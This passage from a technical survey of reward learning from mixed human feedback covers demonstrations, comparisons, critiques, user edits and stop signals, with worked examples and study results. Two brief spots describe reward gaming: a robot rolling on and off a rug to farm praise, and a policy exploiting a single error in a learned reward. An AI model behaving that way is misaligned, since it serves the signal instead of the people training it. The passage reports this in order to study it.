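where β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The robot then asks question Qᵢ, gets answer qᵢ and updates its belief:

bᵢ₊₁(w) ∝ P(qᵢ | Qᵢ, w) × bᵢ(w).

The formula for b₀ is a shortcut that leaves out the denominator of the demonstration likelihood, which sums over every possible trajectory and also depends on w. Suppose one feature counts how often the robot crosses the rug. The demonstrated route around the rug has a count of zero, so the rug's weight drops out of the formula and the demonstration provides no information about the penalty. The full likelihood would take into account that the owner passed up a shorter route across the rug. A designer could reduce the problem by choosing a different feature, such as distance from the rug.

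To choose questions, Palan and colleagues used an existing method that favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this method gives its highest possible score to a comparison of a trajectory with itself. They replaced it with expected information gain, which they write as

gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's expected uncertainty when answering.

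For two identical trajectories, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the robot can't predict the answer. The robot can also subtract a penalty for each question and stop asking when the penalty exceeds the value of even the best question.

In simulation, a robot using DemPref learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as a robot without the demonstration learned from 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing game and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm.

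Palan and colleagues also had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding a box. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref and said they would rather use it in future (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.30), and several complained that the robot took about 45 seconds to produce each question.

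Robots taught only by demonstration often gave too much weight to avoiding the box. When a test placed the box closer to the arm, some didn't try to reach the target. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, so the study shows that comparisons help when demonstrations are hard to give. The study didn't include robots taught by comparisons alone, so the evidence that the demonstration helped comes from the simulations.

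Bıyık and colleagues later ran a study with 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for the real arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier to answer (p < 0.005) and, in the simulated tasks, also preferred the resulting behaviour (p < 0.05).

### Why demonstrations might come first

Processing a fixed set of feedback in a different order doesn't change the posterior, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same likelihoods either way. Order matters only if it changes what feedback the system collects.

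Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 5 points for crossing the rug. The true penalty is 3, and the owner never makes mistakes. The robot gets one demonstration and one question. It can ask either whether avoiding the rug is worth two extra moves or whether it is worth four.

- If the demonstration comes first, the owner takes the way round, which costs two extra moves. The penalty must be 3 or 5. The robot asks about four moves, and the answer tells it which.
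- If the question comes first, the robot asks about two moves, because that splits the four possibilities evenly. The owner says yes, and the penalty must be 3 or 5. The demonstration then shows the same thing, and the robot still can't tell 3 from 5.

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as collecting them last. The owner would give the same demonstration at any time, but the robot can choose a better question after seeing it.

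The proof works for a single question but has a gap for a series, because DemPref picks each question for its immediate value, and the best next question isn't always the start of the best series. The theorem also assumes that the robot can't choose what the person demonstrates, and that its model of the person is correct. It doesn't show that a demonstration is worth the time, since Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when a person is unreliable.

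Bıyık and colleagues tested the order in four simulated tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions. Putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving it out did much more harm than not putting it first. The demonstration was the best trajectory in 500,000 candidate questions, so the test didn't cover starting with a bad one.

### The same sequence in language models

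Language model developers follow the same order, fine-tuning on written answers before they collect comparisons. A pretrained model may not follow an instruction at all, and comparing two such failures is of little use. The fine-tuned model also acts as a kind of prior, because in the ideal solution for the last stage of RLHF, an answer that the demonstrations made very unlikely needs a very high reward to become common.

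Fine-tuning alone sometimes works well. In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), it produced a model that scored higher than its demonstrator on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness, where good answers vary more. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) offers two hypotheses for why RLHF usually does better than fine-tuning. The reward model may generalise to answers that nobody wrote, and the language model may benefit from learning from its own answers instead of people's.

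### Training on both at once

The usual sequence never uses demonstrations to train the reward model. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that this wastes evidence and weights the two types of feedback badly.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. Of 100 demonstrators, 90 write A. In five comparisons, raters choose B four times. In Li and colleagues' idealised analysis, the staged method adds the reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward learned from comparisons, which multiplies the odds:

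odds of A = (90/10) × (1/4) = 2.25, or a probability of 69%.

Fitting both datasets together pools the counts instead:

probability of A = (90 + 1) / (100 + 5) = 87%.

The staged method lets five comparisons outweigh much of the evidence from 100 demonstrations, because it doesn't account for how much data each estimate is based on. It also exaggerates agreement. If 90% of demonstrators and 90% of raters favour A, the staged method gives A odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%, while the joint estimate stays at 90%.

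Pooling the counts assumes that writing A and choosing A are equally good evidence. But a demonstrator may write A out of habit, or because B is harder to write, in which case demonstrations and comparisons need different weights. A developer also may not want to match the demonstrators' 90%, since one who wants the better answer every time would welcome the higher figure.

Li and colleagues' method, called AIHF, looks for the reward model that maximises

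w₁ × (fit to the demonstrations) + (fit to the comparisons),

where w₁ sets the weight of the demonstrations and the fit to them depends on the best policy for that reward. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the reward. To fit the demonstrations, it raises the reward of the demonstrated answers and lowers the reward of the model's current ones. This resembles the automatic comparisons in the Atari experiments, except that AIHF keeps generating new answers for the demonstrations to beat.

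AIHF outperformed staged RLHF on small language models and on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. In simulated robot control, AIHF improved on a good imitation policy, while staged RLHF did not. AIHF required more computation. The "demonstrations" in the small-model tests were preferred answers from a comparison dataset, so those tests don't show what happens when the people who write answers and the people who judge them make different mistakes.

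Some methods merge the stages more simply. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes approaches such as SLiC-HF that add the two training losses together and use the preferred answer in each comparison as the demonstration. Some of these also outperform training in separate stages.

### Searching only near the demonstrator

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) keeps the stages separate but uses the demonstrations more strictly, to rule out policies. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, learns to imitate the demonstrator, draws a boundary around the resulting policy, and uses comparisons only to choose among policies inside it. The boundary's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

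They proved a bound on regret, which here means the total reward lost over T rounds of comparisons relative to the best policy. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, it is at most

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ).

Here γ is the probability of the rarest situation and action that the demonstrator produces. For a fixed T, both terms approach zero as n grows. But the theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy, so unlimited demonstrations would make comparisons unnecessary. It shows that good demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it doesn't address whether comparisons can make up for bad demonstrations.

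BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation alone or comparisons alone in four simulated environments, with simulated raters. Macuglia and colleagues also replaced some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones in a small grid world and measured what share of candidate policies remained inside the boundary:

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
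| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

When 20% of actions were random, even 1,000 demonstrations hardly narrowed the search. This wastes the demonstrator's time, but the comparisons can still find a good policy. A consistent error could be worse, because the demonstrations would all contain the same mistake and could narrow the search to the wrong behaviour.

### Can comparisons undo a bad start?

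That depends on whether the demonstrations made the right answer unlikely or impossible. Suppose the penalty for crossing the rug is equally likely to be 3 points or zero, and the owner mistakenly drives over the rug in a demonstration. The robot again treats the demonstration as a choice between the two routes. If it assumes a β of 2 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, the probability of the true penalty, 3 points, falls to 11%. Two correct comparisons then raise it to 82%.

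If the owner makes the same mistake in three demonstrations, the probability falls to 0.2%, and it takes four correct comparisons to bring it above 50%. It falls this far because the robot treats one habit as three independent pieces of evidence. Something similar may have happened in DemPref's simulated reaching task, where learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues attribute the slower learning to poor demonstrations that concentrated the prior in the wrong place.

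They also found that the robot recovers faster if it adds a third option to each question and the person ranks all three. The third option is the demonstration in the first question and the previous favourite in each later one. After a poor demonstration in the driving task, 10 of these questions taught the robot as much as well over 25 ordinary ones, and after a good demonstration, as much as about 20. Some of this gain may come just from ranking three options instead of choosing between two.

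BRIDGE can't recover this way if its boundary excludes the best policy, because it never shows the rater anything outside that boundary. When Macuglia and colleagues made the radius too small in a simulated reaching task, regret rose and more comparisons couldn't remove it.

The Atari agents were in between, since they could try anything but the imitation rule kept pulling their behaviour back towards the demonstrator's. When Ibarz and colleagues phased the rule out during training, scores rose in Enduro, where the demonstrator was poor, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's example. A designer would therefore need to know how good the demonstrations are before deciding how long to rely on them, and a β fitted on calibration tasks could provide that estimate.

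## What critiques add to other feedback

Comparisons can correct for a poor demonstration, but the person compares whole behaviours, so the system has to work out which part they disliked. A critique can identify that part. In a marked critique, the person labels steps of a trajectory or passages of an answer as good or bad. In a written critique, they put their judgement into words. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* lists commands, counterfactuals, encouragement and explicit preferences among the forms a written critique can take.

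### Finding the fault

Suppose the robot's designer doesn't know where the rug is. It could be on any of the three squares between the start and the goal, with equal probability, and crossing it costs 3 points. The robot drives straight across, and the owner responds in one of these ways:

- Comparison: the owner prefers a route along the top row, which avoids all three squares. With β = 1, this choice has a probability of 73% wherever the rug is, so each square stays at one in three.
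- Rating: a score of 6 out of 10 fits all three squares equally well.
- Correction: after the first move, the owner pushes the robot up a row and keeps it there until it is level with the goal. This shows a better route and suggests that the trouble lay ahead, but the rug could be on either of the two remaining squares.
- Marked critique: the owner marks the second move as bad and the others as fine. If the owner is reliable, the rug is in the centre.
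- Written critique: the owner tells the robot not to cross the rug with muddy wheels. This helps only if the robot can recognise a rug, but it also gives a reason, and clean wheels might be acceptable.

More comparisons could reveal where the rug is, but each gives at most one bit, and identifying one of three equally likely squares takes 1.58 bits. Unlike a correction, a marked critique doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, so the owner can give one without knowing how to fix the mistake.

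### Asking a person to divide up a trajectory

Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, built a system called ARC that shows a person a trajectory and asks them to cut it into good and bad segments. ARC then treats every step as a separate label. Let Q(s, a) be the most reward the robot can still collect if it takes action a in state s. The likelihoods are

P(a is marked good | r) = exp(α·Q(s, a)) / the sum of exp(α·Q(s, b)) over every available action b

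P(a is marked bad | r) = 1 − P(a is marked good | r).

α does the same job as β, and the likelihood of the whole critique is the product over all its steps.

This formula handles ties badly. Suppose the robot is next to the rug with five time steps left, and the penalty is equally likely to be 3 points or zero. The owner marks the move onto the rug as bad. With α = 1, the probability of a 3-point penalty rises only from 50% to 60%, and no value of α can raise it above 67%. Yet a perfectly reliable owner would never mark that move as bad if the penalty were zero. The problem is that, with no penalty, waiting a turn before crossing is as good as crossing immediately. The formula splits the probability of a good mark between these two actions, so each has at least a 50% chance of a bad mark.

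ARC chooses which trajectory to show in three steps:

1. It draws reward functions from its current belief and works out the best trajectory for each. These are the candidates. Each one pursues a single consistent goal, so a person can make sense of it.
2. For each step of a candidate, it calculates the expected information gain from the person's mark, measured by how far the mark would shift its belief.
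3. It adds up these gains, with less weight on later steps because those estimates assume that it predicted the earlier marks correctly. It shows the candidate with the highest total.

Cui and Niekum tested ARC on random 8×8 grids with a simulated expert. They mainly compared it with demonstration queries, in which the expert gives the best action in each of the states where the learner is most uncertain. These queries worked better at first, since naming the right action usually reveals more than marking a wrong one, but ARC slowly caught up. ARC also did much better than critiques of randomly chosen trajectories.

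ARC did better than both when Cui and Niekum counted the expert's effort. Labeling all eight steps of a trajectory took about two cuts on average. But they counted one cut as equal to one demonstrated action, even though a person has to watch and judge all eight steps to place two cuts. No real person took part in the experiment. Errors in the labels also slowed learning, and when 40% of labels were wrong, a lower α helped, much as a lower β helps with an unreliable demonstrator.

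### Practice and critiques

Critiques can also guide a system that already has a score to learn from. Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, trained an agent to command five units against five enemies in a strategy game. Users watched a battle, scrolled back and forth, and marked any available action as good or bad, including actions the agent hadn't taken. The agent then practised alone and looked for the policy that maximised

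λ × (estimated game score) − (1 − λ) × (disagreement with the critiques).

The best λ varied widely between users, so the agent tried 11 values and kept the one whose policy scored highest.

To measure disagreement, Judah and colleagues assumed that a user considers some set of actions equally good. An action belongs to this set with probability 1 − ε₊ if the user marked it good, ε₋ if the user marked it bad, and δ if the user left it unmarked. In the experiments, they set the error rates ε₊ and ε₋ to zero and δ to 0.5, so an unmarked action was as likely to be good as bad.

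They first tested this on recorded critiques from four users. After 100 rounds of practice without critiques, the agent still lost on both of the game's maps, but it won with any one user's full set of critiques. More critiques from the same user generally helped. However, the user with the best result had given only 33 marks, while another on the same map had given 115 and got a much lower score.

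A live study with ten people went differently. Each person spent 30 minutes teaching a version of the agent that learned only from critiques and 60 minutes teaching one that also practised.

| Game score reached | Critiques only | Critiques and practice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 of 10 people | 8 of 10 |
| 80 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

(For a score of 50 with practice, the paper gives a total of 6 of 10, but its counts for the two maps add up to 8.) Most people gave nearly twice as much advice to the version without practice, where they saw the effects of their advice almost at once. In the other version they had to wait three to seven minutes for each practice session, and the agent sometimes came back playing badly, as if it had ignored their advice. Users found this frustrating, and Judah and colleagues think it probably made their critiques worse. A person's reliability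 can therefore depend on how the system responds to them, which a calibration task done beforehand would miss.

### Marking passages in an answer

People can critique a language model's answer by marking passages in it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and tick reasons for each highlight. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version became the preferred answer in a comparison with the previous one.

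Human judges then compared answers from models trained on different data:

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against a version with one passage fixed | 1525 |
| Original answer against the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite, cut to the same number of pairs | 1620 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 |

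The best method's advantage over ordinary comparisons could be small, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. Marking passages and comparing two answers took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than comparing alone, probably because people had to read both answers closely anyway.

CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test rewrites made without human feedback, so some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did test this, using written critiques. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries wrote 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful an answer was, and other people edited some of the answers to follow this feedback. One model learned to imitate the human critiques and another learned to edit answers, so the critiques used to improve new answers are machine-written.

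The table shows scores on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts that a language model grades:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 85.0 |
| Original model critiques and edits its own answers | 84.6 |
| Trained editor, no critiques | 84.5 |
| Trained editor with trained critic | 86.4 |
| The same, with further training for the editor | 87.0 |

Each score has a margin of about 1.5 points, so these differences are weak evidence at best. A weaker starting model improved much more, from 62.4 to 74.8. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the editor did better without critiques (67.4 against 64.4). Critiques may therefore help mainly when an answer's faults are hard to find.

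Early in the project, human editors often ignored the critique and instead changed whatever they thought was wrong with the answer. The researchers had these answers edited again and used the rejected edits as examples of what to avoid.

### Training reward models on written critiques

Some newer reward models write a critique before they choose between two answers. Developers usually train them by rewarding choices that match the human label. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons, and training then reinforces those reasons.

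*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares machine-written critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did so for 44%. The paper's method, RM-NLHF, gives the reward model a bonus if it chooses correctly and the main points of its critique also match the human's. Another model learns to estimate this bonus for examples that have no human critique.

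The bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven individual scores.) The researchers also used the reward models to train language models, and had other language models judge the results. The language model trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons against the one trained without the bonus and lost 39%.

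RM-NLHF did less well in later tests by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*. They used 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

RM-NLHF reduces the human critique to a single score, whereas EnGRICH keeps its separate points. A language model turns each human critique into a checklist, and another model learns to write such checklists for pairs that have no critique. If the reward model's own critique gets m points right, leaves out u and gets e wrong, its score is

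2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets three of five points right scores 0.75 if it leaves out the other two and 0.6 if it gets them wrong. When the reward model chooses wrongly in every attempt at an example, the checklist also shows it what one of its critiques missed. The model then tries again without being told the right choice.

When the researchers removed the checklist score from training, the share of Gemma3-12B's correct choices that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. They also found that results improved as they increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels fixed, which is good evidence that the critiques added something the labels lacked. But models wrote the checklists and judged the critiques' quality, so an error shared by those models could affect both the training and the test.

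### Edits as three types of feedback

People who use writing and coding assistants often fix the output themselves. These edits are corrections, and they cost the developer nothing extra. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can use the same edit in three ways:

- as a demonstration, by training the model to write the edited text
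- as a comparison, in which the edited text beats the original
- as a cost, measured by how much the user changed.

If a user fixes only the worst sentence, the edited text is better than the original but may still be a poor demonstration. Misra and colleagues proved that each way of using edits has different strengths, depending on the users and the data. They therefore trained a separate model for each, plus one that combined demonstrations and comparisons, and let the system shift towards whichever model's answers users edited least. In two writing tasks with simulated users, this worked better than relying on one type of feedback.

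The three uses also treat an unedited answer differently. As a demonstration, it is an example to copy. As a cost, it scores zero, the best possible score. As a comparison, it has no effect because the two texts are identical. If the user was too busy to fix the answer, only the comparison avoids treating the lack of edits as approval.

### What silence means

Marked critiques raise the same problem whenever people leave parts of a behaviour unmarked. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, showed that people use feedback in many different ways. Some trainers praise correct actions and say nothing after mistakes, and others do the reverse. If good and bad actions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives very different meanings to the silence of these three invented trainers:

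| Trainer | Silent after a good action | Silent after a bad action | Chance that an unmarked action was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly marks faults | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Mostly praises | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Often distracted | 80% | 80% | 50% |

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* introduces two algorithms that use silence as evidence in this way, one of which also infers the trainer's strategy as it learns. The algorithms learned faster than methods that treat feedback as a number to maximise. Judah and colleagues' δ could serve a similar purpose, with a value above 0.5 for someone who mostly marks faults.

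Designers can also influence what trainers mean by silence. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers told trainers whether the agent would take their silence as positive or negative. This changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the way they meant it.

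Instructions can't prevent inattention, though. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trainers gave much less feedback later in training than at the start. They may have lost interest, or the agent may have needed less help. Either way, a model that assumes trainers stay silent at a fixed rate would not describe them well.

When CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators left a passage unmarked, that was weak evidence that they approved of it. They agreed moderately well on which answer was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark, partly because nobody had asked them to mark everything. The training method handles this fairly well because most unmarked text appears in both versions of an answer, so comparing the versions provides little information about it.

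### Do people mark faults more readily than merits?

CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked. The annotators may have been biased towards finding fault, or there may have been more to dislike, since the answers came from a small model responding to deliberately difficult questions.

People who train agents tend to give positively biased feedback, according to several studies cited in the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021). Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that people also use praise and criticism for different purposes, so a system can't simply treat one as the negative of the other. The critic trained on HelpSteer3 tended towards description, and the researchers had to generate about four comments to get one that suggested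 an improvement.

These studies don't support a single correction for everyone. A designer could instead measure each person's habits with a calibration task, by showing them behaviour with known faults and merits and counting how many of each they mark. Those counts would give the rates of silence in the table above. *HelpSteer3* tried to reduce harshness by letting annotators see two answers before they finalised their feedback on either.

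### When the same behaviour earns praise and blame

A person may also judge a behaviour by what the system did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that feedback is better understood as a comment on the agent's behaviour than as a reward. A simple version of this idea is

comment = value of this attempt − value of the robot's usual attempt.

The straight route across the rug is worth 3 points. The owner's comment on that route is +3 if the robot usually stands still and earns nothing, but −1 if it usually takes the route around the rug, which is worth 4.

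A system that treats such comments as rewards can learn to collect praise. If the owner praises the robot each time it leaves the rug, the robot can earn more reward by rolling on and off the rug than by going to the goal. Earlier studies found these loops, known as positive reward cycles.

To interpret these comments correctly, the system has to record its policy at the time the person made them. ARC doesn't do this, because its formula compares every action with the alternatives available at that moment. If an owner praised a beginner robot for crossing the rug on its way to the goal, ARC would treat the praise as evidence that the rug hardly matters. A designer could check whether the owner's marks depend on the robot's current policy by showing the owner the same recorded trajectory early and late in training and comparing the marks.

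## Inferring one reward from many types of feedback

The rug's owner may demonstrate a route, compare two others, rate a few more and press the off button once. All of this is evidence about the same reward function, and a system can combine it in several ways:

- Conversion: the system rewrites all the feedback as comparisons and trains one reward model on them. A correction, for instance, becomes a choice of the new version over the old one.
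- Averaging: the system trains a separate reward model for each feedback type and averages their scores.
- Joint inference: the system gives each type its own likelihood and multiplies the likelihoods in a single posterior.

Suppose the penalty for crossing the rug is equally likely to be 3 points or 1. The owner demonstrates the way round, and the robot's model gives that demonstration a probability of 0.6 if the penalty is 3 and 0.3 if it is 1. In a comparison, the owner then picks the straight route, which with β = 1 has a probability of 0.27 if the penalty is 3 and 0.73 if it is 1. Joint inference multiplies each row and rescales the products to sum to 1:

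| Penalty | Demonstration | Comparison | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.162 | 0.43 |
| 1 point | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.219 | 0.57 |

The demonstration alone would give the 3-point penalty a probability of 67%, and the comparison alone would give it 27%. Their average, 47%, is close to the joint answer. Averaging and joint inference differ more when the feedback agrees. If two independent pieces of feedback each make a penalty of 3 twice as likely as a penalty of 1, together they make it four times as likely, which gives it a probability of 80%. Averaging the two separate probabilities would still give 67%.

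In practice, systems that average usually combine reward scores, which have no common unit. Suppose one model has learned from comparisons and another from ratings, and they disagree slightly about the two routes:

| | Way round | Straight route |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 4 | 3 |
| Rating model, scale of 10 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Average of the two | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Rating model, scale of 100 | 58 | 62 |
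| Average of the two | 31 | 32.5 |

With a plain average of the models' scores, the robot goes round the rug if the owner rates out of 10 and over it if the owner rates out of 100. Rescaling each model's scores to the same spread removes this dependence on the rating scale. But a model that has learned almost nothing may give nearly constant scores, and stretching them magnifies their noise. Each model also has to score situations that its feedback never covered, and a plain average gives those guesses as much weight as another model's well-supported estimates.

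Conversion avoids mismatched scales because it uses only one reward model, but it discards information. If two routes are rated 6 and 9, the converted data shows only which route was rated higher, not how good either was.

### Teaching a robot arm through comparisons

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) applies conversion to robot arms that people teach by hand. A person can guide the arm through a whole task, push it to fix part of a movement, or rank its attempts.

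Rankings are already comparisons. To turn a demonstration into comparisons, the system adds smooth random deviations to copies of the path, then trains the reward model to score the original above each copy. It does the same with a corrected segment, and also trains the model to score that segment above the one it replaced. The system adds the losses for the three types, and the designer sets their relative weight by choosing how many comparisons to generate from each. One drawback is that the reward model learns to reward everything about the demonstrated path, including any drift in the person's hand.

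*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also extracts comparisons from when a person steps in. It compares the correction with the behaviour it replaced, and it compares the robot's behaviours before the intervention with one another. For example, the robot may have been doing acceptably a few seconds earlier and badly just before the person reached for it.

Mehta and Losey first tested their method on 15 simulated people, who each gave six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six pieces of any one type or three each of any two types (p < 0.05).

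In the user study, 15 people each taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, with five people per task: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Each person gave six pieces of feedback with each of four methods: the combined method, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations and corrections, the method that Ibarz and colleagues had developed for Atari games, and imitation. The combined method had lower regret than the other three when the arm had to keep away from the person, and lower regret than all but imitation on the other two tasks.

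Participants thought the robot learned the task better with the combined method than with any of the others. They did not find the robot significantly easier to teach with this method, and their preference for the method over imitation was not significant (p = 0.35).

The study shows that the whole system works with real people, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing feedback types, because the methods also differed in their learning algorithms and in how long they took. Two took more than 15 minutes, compared with about 10 for the combined method. No participant taught the combined method's algorithm with only one type of feedback, so the evidence for mixing comes from the simulation.

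More feedback can also make a robot behave worse when the reward model leaves out a relevant feature. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people teaching a robot with DemPref, which needs a list of the features that might matter. With the full list, DemPref did better than their own method. With one of the three features missing, the robot's behaviour got worse as DemPref received more comparisons, because DemPref attributed answers about the missing feature to the two listed features.

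### Six types of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues compared more types of feedback on a larger scale. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive comparisons. A description scores a group of similar situations and actions, such as "driving onto a rug is bad", and a descriptive comparison says which of two such groups is better. For each type, they trained a separate reward model on about 10,000 pieces of feedback, in six simulated locomotion tasks, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

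Several types of feedback matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally gave the best policies, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. However, the descriptions had an unrealistic advantage because the simulator grouped the data into 10,000 clusters and reported the average true reward of each, which no person could do.

The feedback types also differed in how well they tolerated noise. Reward models trained on descriptions stayed the most accurate as noise increased, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Reward models trained on demonstrations were less accurate from the start but lost less. Policies often degraded less than the reward models used to train them, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly flips the labels of nearly equal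 pairs, so the reward model learns mainly from clear differences. Real people also make mistakes on easy pairs, which this kind of noise rarely produces.

A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better policy. In Ant, a task with a four-legged walker, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true one, but the policies fell short of the expert's. In Humanoid, policies came close to the expert's even though the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true one, especially those learned from demonstrations. A policy depends only on which actions score highest, so a reward can be wrong about most values and still rank the best action first. It can also be right nearly everywhere but have one error that the policy exploits.

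Metz and colleagues then averaged the six reward models, both with equal weights and with more weight on the more certain models. The average matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, but did no better than a typical single type in Walker2d, a walking task. In a preliminary test on HalfCheetah, they rescaled the models' outputs before averaging them. Every pair without corrections, the weakest type on that task, beat both of its members, while mixes that included corrections did worse. A weak type can therefore make an average worse even when the scales match.

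### A separate likelihood for each type

Baur and colleagues tried joint inference with MAVRL, a method that learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. It models comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and demonstrations action by action.

For ratings, let c₁, c₂ and so on be the thresholds between scores, and let F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The probability that trajectory ξ gets score k is

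P(k | r) = F(cₖ − r(ξ)) − F(cₖ₋₁ − r(ξ)).

Suppose the owner's thresholds on either side of a 6 are 2 and 4 points. If the penalty for crossing the rug is 3, the straight route is worth 3 points and gets a 6 with probability F(1) − F(−1), or 46%. If there is no penalty, the route is worth 6 points and gets a 6 with probability F(−2) − F(−4), or 10%. So a 6 is evidence for the penalty.

For stops, the model assumes that the person loses patience as the robot's mistakes add up. Let Δₜ be the reward that the robot gave up at step t by not taking the best action. The chance of a stop at step τ, if none has happened yet, is

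h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ × the sum over t ≤ τ of ρ^(τ−t) × Δₜ).

A larger λ means a less patient person, and a ρ below 1 means the person gradually forgets earlier mistakes. The likelihood of a stop at step τ is h(τ) times the probability of no stop at any earlier step.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, and the robot drives straight at the rug. Its first move loses no points, because it still has time to go round. Its second move, onto the rug, loses 1 point if the penalty is 3 and 7 points if it is 9. The owner then presses the button with a probability of 39% if the penalty is 3 and 97% if it is 9.

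This owner reacts to what the robot has already done, but in the model that Jeon and colleagues use, the owner may press the button before the robot reaches the rug. MAVRL's formula gives an early press zero probability, whatever the penalty. It also gives zero probability to an accidental press while the robot is behaving perfectly, so one slip could rule out the true reward. A designer could avoid this by adding a small constant chance of a press.

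All four likelihoods share one reward model. A neural network called the encoder takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. During training, the system draws rewards from this distribution and calculates how probable they make the recorded feedback. Demonstrations and stops depend on what happens later, so a second network estimates the long-term value of each action. Training maximises

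fit to the feedback − w₁ × distance from the prior + w₂ × consistency between rewards and long-term values.

Designers have to choose or estimate β for comparisons and demonstrations, the thresholds for ratings, and λ and ρ for stops. These parameters determine how strongly each feedback type counts, so designers don't have to set a weight for each type by hand.

The amount of feedback should matter too, because Bayes' rule adds up the log-likelihoods of every piece of feedback. But the written objective in Baur and colleagues' paper averages the log-likelihoods within each type and then adds the averages, so 64 comparisons together have no more weight against a demonstration than one comparison would.

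### Does a mix beat the best single type?

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL with simulated feedback in three grid worlds and three control tasks. They scored the final policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward:

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
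| Sparse grid | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
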